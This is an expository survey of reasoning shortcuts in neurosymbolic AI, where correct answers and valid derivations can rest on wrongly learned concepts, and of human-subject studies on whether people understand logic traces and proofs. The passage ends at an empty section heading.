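A derivation can follow the rules at every step, match the computation exactly and still be wrong about the image. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a digit network that trains on only two examples. In one, an image of a 4 and an image of a 5 add up to 9. In the other, an image of a 3 and an image of a 2 add up to 5. The network could learn to read all four digits correctly. But it could also learn to read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, it would get both answers right. The trace for the images of the 4 and the 5 would then be:

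```
addition(a, b, 9)
  digit(a, 3)     1.0   (network)
  digit(b, 6)     1.0   (network)
  9 is 3 + 6            (arithmetic)
```

The arithmetic is valid, and anyone who reruns the program will get the same result, but both neural facts are false. The network learned from two equations with four unknown digits. There are ten ways to write 9 as a sum of two digits and six ways to write 5, so 60 readings fit the examples, and 59 of them get at least one digit wrong. The mistake becomes visible only when the digits appear in a new combination. Given the 4 and the 3, this network would read them as 3 and 1 and answer 4 instead of 7.

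### When the rules change

The car that stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light has the same problem. More training data of the same kind would not help, even if it covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because a red light and a pedestrian both lead to the same decision.

Suppose the developers now reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

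```
go(X) :- emergency(X), not pedestrian(X).
```

A person steps into the road, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The rule and the derivation are correct. The network is at fault, even though it had made the right decision on every image in its previous task.

Verification can fail for the same reason. Engineers sometimes try to prove formally that a car always stops for pedestrians, relying on a trained network to define what counts as a pedestrian. If the network has the wrong concept, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out, however, that shortcuts do no harm if all one wants is accurate, rule-abiding decisions on familiar tasks. Shortcuts matter when people read the concepts or reuse them.

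### Counting the wrong readings

During training, the concepts are unknowns that the system has to infer from the answers. Write *g* for the true concepts in an image and α(*g*) for the concepts that the network reports. As before, *S* is the function that the logic program computes. The network gets every training answer right if

$$S(\alpha(g)) = S(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

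The intended solution is the one in which α changes nothing. Any other α that satisfies the condition is a reasoning shortcut.

For the car, *g* has four values. Three of them (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) lead to "stop", and the network can map each of them to any of the three. The fourth leads to "go" and has to stay the same. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, if *M* combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of remappings by *M* to the power of *M*. For a network that looks at two digit images together, the sum 9 alone contributes a factor of ten billion.

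The number of shortcuts also depends on the training data and the network. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two digit-addition examples removes every shortcut, because the network must then read the 5 as 5, which fixes the 4, the 3 and the 2. If the same network reads each image separately, the complete addition task has no shortcuts. The car example would have none either if one network could see only the traffic light and another only the road. A different training loss can also rule out some remappings.

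Changing the type of neurosymbolic system, however, makes little difference. Once the concepts are certain, the same answer follows from them in DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. All three therefore share every shortcut in which the network is certain of its concepts.

Weaker training signals allow even cruder solutions. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the addition task with three images and no known sum, which requires only that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as a 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such cases as a separate kind of shortcut. A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q.

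### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, explain shortcuts as symmetries in the rules. They treat the meanings of a network's outputs as unknowns and ask whether the rules allow only one solution. In their main example, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The rules require that the outputs meant for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those meant for 1 and 2 do too. There are eight solutions, because swapping the digits within a pair or exchanging the two pairs still satisfies the rules.

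One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two meanings and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but a task can have shortcuts even when every such swap breaks a rule. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but replacing 0, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 0 does not.

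Deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Takemura and colleagues nevertheless used a logic solver to check eight tasks from rsbench in about half a second or less each, though the solver stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench for studying shortcuts.

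| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each output has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in scenes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (real driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
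| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set could leave fewer shortcuts.

They then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. This worked well for the digit tasks, which needed only one or two fixes. Kandinsky needed eight and BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each output, so a person had to specify every concept by hand and the rules no longer helped to determine any of them.

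### What theory can guarantee

If a task has no shortcuts in which the network is certain of its concepts, a probabilistic system that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This theorem assumes unlimited data, correct rules, and concepts that can be read off the image and fully determine the answer. Without a condition ensuring that only the right concepts fit the answers, a sufficiently flexible network can get every answer right with arbitrarily wrong concepts.

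Real systems don't fit their data perfectly, and a small error rate in the answers can come with a larger one in the concepts. Marconato and colleagues review a result for networks that read each of *k* images separately. The result applies when *k* copies of one concept never give the same answer as *k* copies of another. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all differ. The share of wrong concepts is then at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the share of wrong answers. For two images and 1% wrong sums, the bound is 10% times that constant.

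The rules also make some concepts easier to learn than others. For example, if the training label is the larger of two digits and all labels are equally common, 0 should be the easiest digit to learn, because the label is 0 only when both digits are 0. But if all digits are equally common, 9 is easier to learn than 0, because 9 is the label for 19% of the pairs and 0 for only 1%. A trace may therefore be reliable for one symbol and unreliable for another, even though the same network produced both.

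### How often the concepts are wrong

Bortolotti and colleagues concluded from their experiments with rsbench that obtaining good concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" for both neurosymbolic and purely neural models. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) give figures for three rsbench tasks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network learns from the sums of only some pairs of digits. DeepProbLog identified 8% of the digits correctly, which is no better than guessing, and Logic Tensor Networks identified 13%. DeepProbLog used only about a third of the available concept values because it had merged several digits into one. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, it got 39% of the concepts right.

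These figures include test images for which the system gave the wrong answer, so they don't directly measure how often a correct answer rests on wrong concepts. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* comes closer, because it examines questions that a system trained with Scallop got right and a large pretrained model, given only a prompt, got wrong. The Scallop system's intermediate symbols were right in none of these cases on CLUTRR, a task about family relationships in short texts, in 14% on CLEVR, and in 16% on identifying plants from their leaves. This selection favours questions where the correct symbols are hard to find or lead to the wrong answer, so the overall rates are probably higher.

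For the leaves, human raters rejected Scallop's description of the margin in 59% of cases, the shape in 60% and the texture in 47%. On texture, however, the raters agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. If people can't tell from a photo whether a leaf is glossy or smooth, it is unclear what a correct value for texture would be.

Some of these errors come from an incomplete program rather than from the shortcuts above. In one CLUTRR example, the program could not derive the right answer from the true facts, but the trained network still reached it by predicting the false fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy. The paper calls both kinds of error "symbol hallucination" because an incomplete program can make wrong symbols necessary for a correct answer.

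### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose to anchor each concept to a few labelled images. Their network turns every image into a vector. The average of the vectors for a concept's labelled images is its prototype, and the network assigns a new image to concepts according to how close it is to each prototype. If **z** is the vector of the new image and **p**_c is the prototype of concept *c*, the probability of *c* is

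$$\pi(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

where the sum runs over all competing concepts, such as the ten digits. Training still uses the rules and the answers, but each update now also depends on how similar the image is to the labelled examples. A network that wanted to call every 4 a 3 would have to move the 4s away from the labelled 4 that they resemble.

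Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured the F1 score for concepts, which combines the share of predicted concepts that are right with the share of true concepts that the network finds. Each concept counts equally, and a perfect score is 100%. For comparison, they first trained an ordinary network on the same labelled images. For the two artificial tasks, they also gave this network more than 150 altered copies of those images.

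| Task | Labelled images | DeepProbLog | Labelled images first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 8% | 5% | 16% |

One labelled example per concept was enough to almost solve MNIST-EvenOdd. On Kand-Logic, the ordinary network did nearly as well, so most of the improvement there came from having labels. The method also depends on having an example of every concept. With one Kand-Logic concept unlabelled, the score fell from 94% to 65%, and with two it fell to 42%.

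The result for real driving is much weaker. Each of the 126 images needed labels for 21 concepts, or 2,646 yes-or-no decisions, and the concepts were still mostly wrong. The theory behind the method assumes that the images of each concept form their own cluster. This is plausible for handwritten digits but harder to achieve for street scenes, where one image contains many things.

### Other remedies and their cost

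Marconato and colleagues review about ten remedies. The most reliable need more labels, and the cheaper ones rule out only some shortcuts.

| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | people to label training images | combinations of concepts without labels |
| A second task | labels for that task | readings that fit both tasks |
| Additional rules | an expert, but no labels | some rules, such as addition, can't change |
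| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | a second network, but no labels | consistent swaps of concepts |
| Separate processing of objects | a way to isolate each object | confusion between concepts of one object |
| Spreading predictions over all concepts | almost nothing | any shortcut that uses all concepts |

A new rule can be very effective. If the car's program includes a rule that a light can't be red and green at once, the network can no longer label a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light as a red light, provided the training data contains such scenes.

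It is hard to choose a second task that rules out every wrong reading. In the example with four digits, suppose the network must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. It could still read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend the product instead and state that only the correct reading gives the right sums and products. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would also get them right, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together would leave only the correct reading.

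Reconstruction stops a network from giving two different digits the same label, because it could not recover both images if it did. It has no effect on the original misreading, in which each digit has its own wrong label. Renaming the concepts afterwards can sometimes repair such a model, but not if it has merged several concepts into one.

Combining remedies can help, but not predictably. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested labels for every 4 and every 9, reconstruction, and spreading the predictions on MNIST-EvenOdd. DeepProbLog's F1 score stayed below 10% with each remedy alone. Labels and spreading together raised it to 96%, but the same combination reached only 31% with the semantic loss. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including concept supervision, prevents all shortcuts.

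### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

If shortcuts remain, a trace could at least mark which concepts are doubtful. The probabilities in an ordinary trace don't do this, because neurosymbolic systems tend to assign very high probabilities even to badly grounded concepts. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights may still give `red_light` a probability of 0.99.

A method called bears trains several networks, typically five to ten, to give correct answers while predicting concepts as differently from one another as possible. For the car, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians. They can't label green lights differently without giving some wrong answers. Averaging their predictions therefore gives low confidence for the two interchangeable concepts and high confidence for the green light. The method requires no concept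 labels, but it shows where labels would be most useful, and in experiments it reduced the number that people had to provide.

The average is hard to show in a trace. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road, and half of the networks predict only a red light and half only a pedestrian. Each network gives a probability of 1 that the car must stop, so their average is also 1. But a trace would show 0.5 for each concept, and a reader who treated the concepts as independent would calculate the probability of having to stop as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The independence assumption also makes it harder for a single network to represent this kind of uncertainty. Neurosymbolic diffusion models avoid the assumption and need only one trained model. According to Marconato and colleagues, these models match or improve on bears in how well their confidence reflects their accuracy.

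Low confidence is a useful warning, but high confidence does not prove that a concept is right. Without shortcuts, all perfectly trained networks must agree, but they can also agree because they have all learned the same wrong concept.

### Concept leakage

A concept's probability can also carry information that its name does not convey. This is called concept leakage, and it can happen even when the concepts look correct. The theorems above don't cover leakage when the concepts leave out something that affects the answer, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions can happen in practice.

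The program has no symbol for the fallen tree in front of the car, but suppose the training data contains such images with the label "stop". The network can only fit them by raising the probability of a red light or a pedestrian. It might learn to give 0.4 to each when it detects a tree and 0.01 to each when the road is clear. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 for the tree and about 0.02 for the clear road, so the car makes the right decision both times.

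An engineer testing the concepts would probably count any probability below 0.5 as "no". By that measure the network has perfect concept accuracy, because neither image contains a red light or a pedestrian. But the probabilities now encode whether there is a fallen tree, and the trace would show that the car stopped because of a possible red light.

One test is to round the probabilities to 0 or 1 before they reach the program. In this example, the car would then drive into the tree, which would expose the leak. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. With the two unclear digits from earlier, it would change the answer from 7 to 6 even though nothing leaked. A better test is to collect all images to which the network assigns a red-light probability of about 0.4 and check whether about 40% of them contain a red light. If many show trees instead, the number is not the probability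 of a red light. This check needs concept labels, which these systems were supposed to make unnecessary.

If developers added a concept for obstacles, the network would no longer need to misuse the other two. But they would first have to notice that something was missing, and they would have little reason to look because the decisions were accurate.

### Supervised concepts and pretrained models

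Defenders of neurosymbolic systems can reply that these problems come from training networks only on answers, which is avoidable. Concept bottleneck models, for example, learn their concepts from labels that people provide. Marra and colleagues consider this a way to make the intended meanings explicit, but note that it gives up the promise of learning from answers alone. Someone must also choose the right set of concepts, and the BDD-OIA results suggest that a small set of labels is not enough for realistic images. Even with good concept labels, a system that also learns its rules may learn the wrong ones.

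Using a pretrained model takes less work. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning* argues that developers should stop training special networks and instead get the symbols from a large pretrained model. Such a model learned what "red light" means from a huge number of images and texts, and nothing in that training pushes it to adapt the meaning to a particular program. If it makes a mistake, the answer is more likely to be wrong too, so the mistake is easier to notice. This advantage would shrink if developers tuned the model or its prompt on the answers.

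In the paper's 2025 experiments, the best prompted model beat the best trained system by 39 percentage points on CLUTRR and by 15 on CLEVR. It lost by 11 points on sums of five digits, by 25 on handwritten formulas and by 31 on leaves. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far behind the best available, and the gap generally narrowed as the models got larger. The low share of correct symbols in the leaf experiment suggests that part of the trained system's lead there came from wrong symbols that happened to lead to the right plant label.

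Marconato and colleagues are more cautious, expecting pretraining to help separate elementary concepts such as colours and shapes but citing findings that pretrained models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. They also describe symbol hallucination as a problem of prompted language models, although the paper that introduced the term measured it in networks trained with Scallop. Marra and colleagues add that models that take their concepts from pretrained systems may inherit mismatches in meaning as well as useful knowledge. Pretraining therefore removes much of the pressure towards shortcuts, but a developer still has to check the concepts for the specific task. A general understanding of "pedestrian", for instance, doesn't settle whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as one.

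### The unexplained neural step

Even when `red_light(img)` is true, the trace does not show how the network recognized the red light. It may have detected the lit lamp, or it may have relied on the cars waiting at the line. On a busy afternoon, either method would produce the same 0.9 and the same derivation, but a network that learned from its training images to rely on waiting cars could miss the light on an empty street at night.

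Some of the experiments with pretrained models hint at this problem. In one sum of five digits, the last image looks more like a 1, but its correct label is 2. Gemini read it as a 1, while Scallop's network read it as a 2. The researchers suspect that the network had memorised peculiarities of the dataset. They also added a little random noise to the images, which cut the trained systems' accuracy by 21 and 11 percentage points on two of the datasets, and the prompted models' accuracy by 6 points on each.

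Marra and colleagues suggest investigating how a network arrived at a concept with methods from outside the logic program, such as identifying the circuits in the network that carry out the computation. This is a larger task with a pretrained model, because a general-purpose network with billions of parameters then computes the step from the pixels to `digit(b, 1)`, and the trace records only its output.

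## Whether people can read the traces

A search of arXiv for papers since June 2024 found no experiments testing whether people understand traces from DeepProbLog, Scallop or a similar system. The evidence comes instead from purely symbolic systems, whose rules and proofs researchers have been showing to people for decades.

### What MYCIN's users could ask

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics by applying hundreds of hand-written if-then rules. When it prompted for a test result, the physician could type "why" to see the rule it was evaluating. After it reached a conclusion, the physician could type "how" to see the rules that had led to it. Together, these answers formed a faithful trace of the program's reasoning.

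William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, argued in 1983 that they left out the reasons behind them. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule didn't include this because MYCIN could give the right advice without it. A student who knew only the rule could not judge when a severe infection might justify an exception. Other conditions had no medical purpose. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it considered alcoholism, simply to avoid questions about a child's drinking, and a trace listed both conditions in the same way. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Clancey doubted plain if-then rules were adequate for teaching, or for people who had to change rules someone else had written.

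Neurosymbolic traces also don't justify their rules, and they don't show how the network recognised a concept. Most people know why cars stop at red lights, so the car's rules need no justification, but medical rules often do. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (2026) describes a DeepProbLog program for detecting strokes that can run on a person's device, so the reader of its traces might know neither medicine nor logic.

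### Rules that people can apply but not discover

Muggleton and colleagues tested how well people understand logic programs. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

Their first experiment had 78 cognitive science students, all with some training in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. The students read short programs that defined family relationships under meaningless names. One looked much like this:

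```
p(A, B) :- q(A, C), q(C, B).
q(A, B) :- father(A, B).
q(A, B) :- mother(A, B).
```

The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds between two particular people, and tried to name `p`, in this case "grandparent". Those who found the right name answered 6.6 questions correctly on average, and those who gave a wrong name answered 5.0. The gap was largest for "ancestor", which requires recursion, where the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly. Finding the name may help people answer the questions, but Muggleton and colleagues point out that being good at the questions may also help people find the name.

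Some students saw the names `father` and `mother` in the rules, while others saw meaningless codes instead. The familiar names made the programs easier to understand. Readers of a neurosymbolic trace would probably rely just as much on names such as `red_light`, so a badly grounded concept with a familiar name is likely to mislead them.

The second experiment used an invented chemistry problem with the same structure as "grandparent". Of the 43 students, 22 first had to work out the rules from examples alone, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed then answered an average of 1.8 of the seven questions correctly. After they saw the rules that a program called Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.2 on a similar test. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but probably not most of it, because the students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.3.

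This is good evidence that people can use symbolic rules they could not have found themselves. But the setting was much simpler than a neurosymbolic system, with certain facts, only four rules, and students who knew Prolog. Even so, the students who saw the rules from the start missed more than a third of the questions. They also studied a whole program rather than the derivation of a single answer.

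The format of rules also affects how well people understand them. In one earlier study summarised by Muggleton and colleagues, people worked faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In another, people described a category three times as accurately from a set of independent rules as from an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if all the previous ones have failed. Pure logic programs resemble the independent rules, because the order of their rules doesn't affect their answers. A third study found that people understood a system better when it explained why it had acted than when it explained why it had not acted differently. Miller's survey found that people tend to ask contrastive questions, but this result suggests the answers can be harder to understand.

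### Explanations that did harm

Rules can also make people worse at a task, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Participants played the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses won by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers recruited 90 people online, and their main analysis covered two groups of 29 whose initial scores were close to average. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then took a second test of 15. During practice, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had prepared from rules learned by a program called MIPlain.

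The effect of the explanations depended on how far ahead a player had to think. They made no difference in positions winnable in one move, improved choices in positions winnable in two (p = 0.028), and worsened choices in positions that took three (p = 0.005).

A pair is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is free. To win in two moves, a player must make a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none. To win in three moves, the player must first make exactly one pair, the opponent must reply so that no pair remains, and the position must then be winnable in two moves. Nobody in the experiment could describe this strategy well afterwards.

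Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. Applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it, which fails when a win is one move away. The rule must also be small enough to learn. They model learning as a search through all the programs a person might consider. If a program has *n* rules, each built from one of *m* templates with at most *j* conditions, and there are *p* predicates to choose from, the number of candidates is at most

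$$m^n \, p^{(1+j)n}$$

Four templates, two predicates and two conditions per rule give about a thousand possible programs with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this account of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits at two rules for the online group and four for a group of students, based on what participants in the same experiment could put into words. The student group had only 13 people and showed no clear effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either, partly because many adults already played well.

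Participants in Ai and colleagues' experiment had to learn a strategy and apply it from memory, which is harder than reading a trace because an engineer can keep a derivation on the screen. The limit for traces may therefore be higher than two to four rules. But the experiment is relevant to anyone who wants to predict how the system will behave on the next image, because they have to learn from the trace.

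### Removing and grouping details

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) is the study whose traces most resemble neurosymbolic ones. It used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the solutions to a problem are sets of facts that satisfy the rules. The tool xclingo turned the reasoning into a trace, which participants read as a nested list in plain English.

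One of their simplified examples classifies flowers:

```
needs_water :- habitat_water.
needs_water :- habitat_mud.
scent :- spiky, needs_water, large_head.
```

Removal and clustering both shorten the traces. Removal drops conditions that don't help tell the options apart. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, for example, the trace can omit that condition. Clustering merges details that lead to the same result, so that "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".

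A simplification is acceptable if it doesn't matter whether one simplifies before or after solving the problem. Write *P* for the program, *F* for the facts of one case, *AS* for the resulting solutions and *m* for the simplification, which replaces a removed fact with "true" and gives all the facts in a cluster the same name. Then for every case *F* in a chosen set χ,

$$m(AS(P \cup F)) = AS(m(P) \cup m(F))$$

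The online experiment covered flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each topic, participants saw two positive examples with explanations. They then classified six new specimens without explanations and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person saw only one of four kinds of explanation. Saribatur and colleagues report a final sample of 99 people, but their four groups add up to 97.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy compared with full trace | Answer time compared with full trace |
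|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 19 | | |
| Clustering | 19 | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Clustering and removal | 44 | higher (p = 0.016) | shorter (p = 0.018) |

The kind of explanation had a barely significant overall effect on accuracy (p = 0.049) and a clearer effect on answer time (p = 0.001). Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort, but the evidence for removal is indirect. People who saw both simplifications answered faster than those who saw only clustering (p = 0.017), which suggests that removal made the difference. Removal alone had no significant effect in the reported pairwise tests, though with only 15 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

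The accuracy results are also fragile. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for six tests would require p values below about 0.008. If the reported p values are uncorrected, neither improvement in accuracy would meet that threshold.

Neither confidence nor ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between the groups, so the people who had learned more from a clustered trace didn't notice the benefit. Across all groups, average confidence was 80 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones, so participants had some sense of when they were right but were still fairly confident when they were wrong. They also did better on positive specimens (82% correct) than on negative ones (70%), which is a concern for traces because derivations only show how a conclusion holds.

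The experiment was easier than real use. Saribatur and colleagues chose which details to remove by looking at all the specimens in each topic, including those in the test, so no removed condition could affect an answer. In practice, nobody knows all the future cases, and a reader who had learned the shortened flower rule would wrongly expect a scent from a new flower without spiky leaves. The participants also received each specimen's attributes in a table, not from a neural network that could get them wrong, and the task involved no probabilities.

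### Trees, texts and proofs to explore

Another line of research comes from ontologies, which are collections of logical statements, or axioms, about how concepts relate. When an ontology implies something surprising, its developers can ask for a justification, a minimal set of axioms from which that conclusion follows. A justification is the counterpart of a minimal witness. It is often enough to find an error, but the reader has to work out how the axioms combine, so researchers have also tried showing full proofs.

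*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies with almost 400 participants in total. In the first, 16 university students with some knowledge of logic read proofs as trees or as text, in long and short versions. They rated the short versions as easier in both formats. When they ranked all four, the short tree came first and the long text last. The second study tested 101 people online, more than half of whom had never worked with propositional logic. They had to decide which statements followed from others and fill a gap in a proof tree. Their average score was 16 out of 24, and scores on a short test of general reasoning accounted for 30% of the variation.

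Alrabbaa and colleagues expected people with more experience or ability in logic to benefit from different proof formats than beginners, but found no evidence of this. Most participants preferred short trees, but this had no effect on how well they understood the proofs. Interviews about software for displaying proofs, in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), suggest that even specialists differ in what they like. Ten regular users of such logics compared a condensed and a detailed proof of the same result. Six found the condensed one easier, one preferred the detailed one and three saw no difference.

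Breaking a proof into parts has drawbacks too. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues studied mathematical proofs rearranged into a hierarchy with summaries. Some students valued the summaries, but many complained that the proofs jumped around and that they had to search different parts for related information. A derivation tree with collapsible branches could cause the same problems.

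A more promising idea is to let readers experiment. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) links a written mathematical proof to a version that the proof checker Lean can run. In the proof that *x*² − 1 is not prime for any integer *x* greater than 2, a reader can move a slider to 5 and see every step worked out for that number. Moving it to 2, where *x*² − 1 is the prime number 3, shows which step fails. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on.

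Sixteen computer science students each studied one set of proofs in explorable form and another as plain text with the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes per set and later answered questions from memory. Their answers scored 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used compared their summaries of the proofs and preferred those from the explorable version in 78% of comparisons on one set and 90% on the other. The students were no better at putting scrambled proof steps back in order after using the explorable version than after using the chatbot.

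The formal proof may not have caused the improvement directly. On average, students tried about eleven examples with the explorable version but asked the chatbot fewer than three questions, so the tool's speed may have helped them. Kambhamettu and colleagues regard the speed as part of the same mechanism, because running the formal proof makes the examples so quick. The study also had no group that read the proofs without any tool, and it didn't measure how much the students remembered in the long run.

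Neurosymbolic systems are well suited to this kind of exploration because their rules are already executable. Kambhamettu and colleagues had to use language models to connect prose to Lean, which recovered only 19 of 22 dependencies in one proof. In the car example, a developer could add a switch for each neural fact. A reader could then turn off the red-light fact, rerun the program and see whether the car would still stop.

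### Wrong answers and uncertain facts

An explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer. Ai and colleagues cite studies in which users relied too much on explanations from inaccurate systems. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that formal backing could make errors in their worked examples seem more credible than they should. Neurosymbolic traces seem especially prone to this problem, because the derivation can be valid even when the system has misread an image.

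The experiments above give little evidence of how large the risk is, because nearly all of their explanations were correct. The main exception is the first study by Alrabbaa and colleagues, which used valid proofs of absurd medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger also amputates the whole hand. Some participants immediately spotted the implausible axiom without looking at the proof. The researchers switched to made-up words for the later studies so that background knowledge could not interfere.

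That background knowledge helps people check a neurosymbolic system. A reader who sees `digit(a, 3)` beside an image of a 4 can notice the error, which is harder to notice from the sum alone. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues more generally that explanations are effective only if they work together with people's intuitions about the task. Readers are therefore more likely to notice a misread digit in a trace than a misjudged leaf texture, on which the human raters in the previous section hardly agreed. The trace also helps only if the display includes the image.

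Researchers could test directly whether people can read the traces by showing them correct and incorrect answers from a neurosymbolic system, half of them with a trace, and counting how many incorrect answers they accept with and without one. The test should also include correct answers that rest on wrong concepts, because a trace could reveal errors there that can't be seen from the answer alone.

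Another gap is that none of these experiments attached probabilities to facts or proofs, and readers may misjudge them. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged it more probable that a woman was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Additional uncertain facts could likewise make a derivation more convincing while lowering its probability. Readers might also mistakenly add up the probabilities of overlapping derivations. It is an open question whether a better display can prevent these mistakes.

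### Measuring explanations without readers

Researchers who claim that people can understand their explanations often don't test this on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 237 papers that used terms consistent with such a claim and found that 54% tested it on people, which is 0.7% of all explainable AI papers. The 0.7% is probably somewhat too low because the review searched by keyword, which would miss experiments described in other words. The share among neurosymbolic papers could also be quite different. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 neurosymbolic studies, urges caution about the explainability of these systems even though their logic is often readable. The experiments above mostly tested students and people recruited online, and none set out to test professional auditors.

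Many papers evaluate explanations with a formula instead of testing them on readers. In *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues (2026) set out to correct the field's neglect of explanation quality. They built two systems that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs and produce a proof for each prediction. They assessed the explanations mainly by the accuracy of the predictions and by "coherence", the share of queries for which two models give the same top answer.

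Neither number depends on what the proofs look like. A better system can even score lower on coherence. On the hardest of three geography tasks, the two new systems scored about 0.98 for how highly they ranked the correct answer, while ComplEx, the comparison model without proofs, scored 0.87. Their coherence with ComplEx was only about 0.8, and a score of 1 would have required them to make the same mistakes as ComplEx.

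Other measures at least describe the proof. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) uses several:

- The size of a proof is the number of statements in it, counting repetitions.
- Its cutwidth reflects how many statements a reader has to keep in mind at once when reading the proof from top to bottom in the best possible order.
- Its bushiness is 1 for a simple chain and rises as the proof branches. A full binary tree with five levels has 31 statements and scores 31/5 = 6.2.

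These measures are plausible proxies for effort, and cutwidth corresponds to a known limit of human memory. But Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept them only after a test with readers, and the studies by Alrabbaa and colleagues support shortness only as a measure of what people prefer, not of what they understand.

### Ways to shorten a trace

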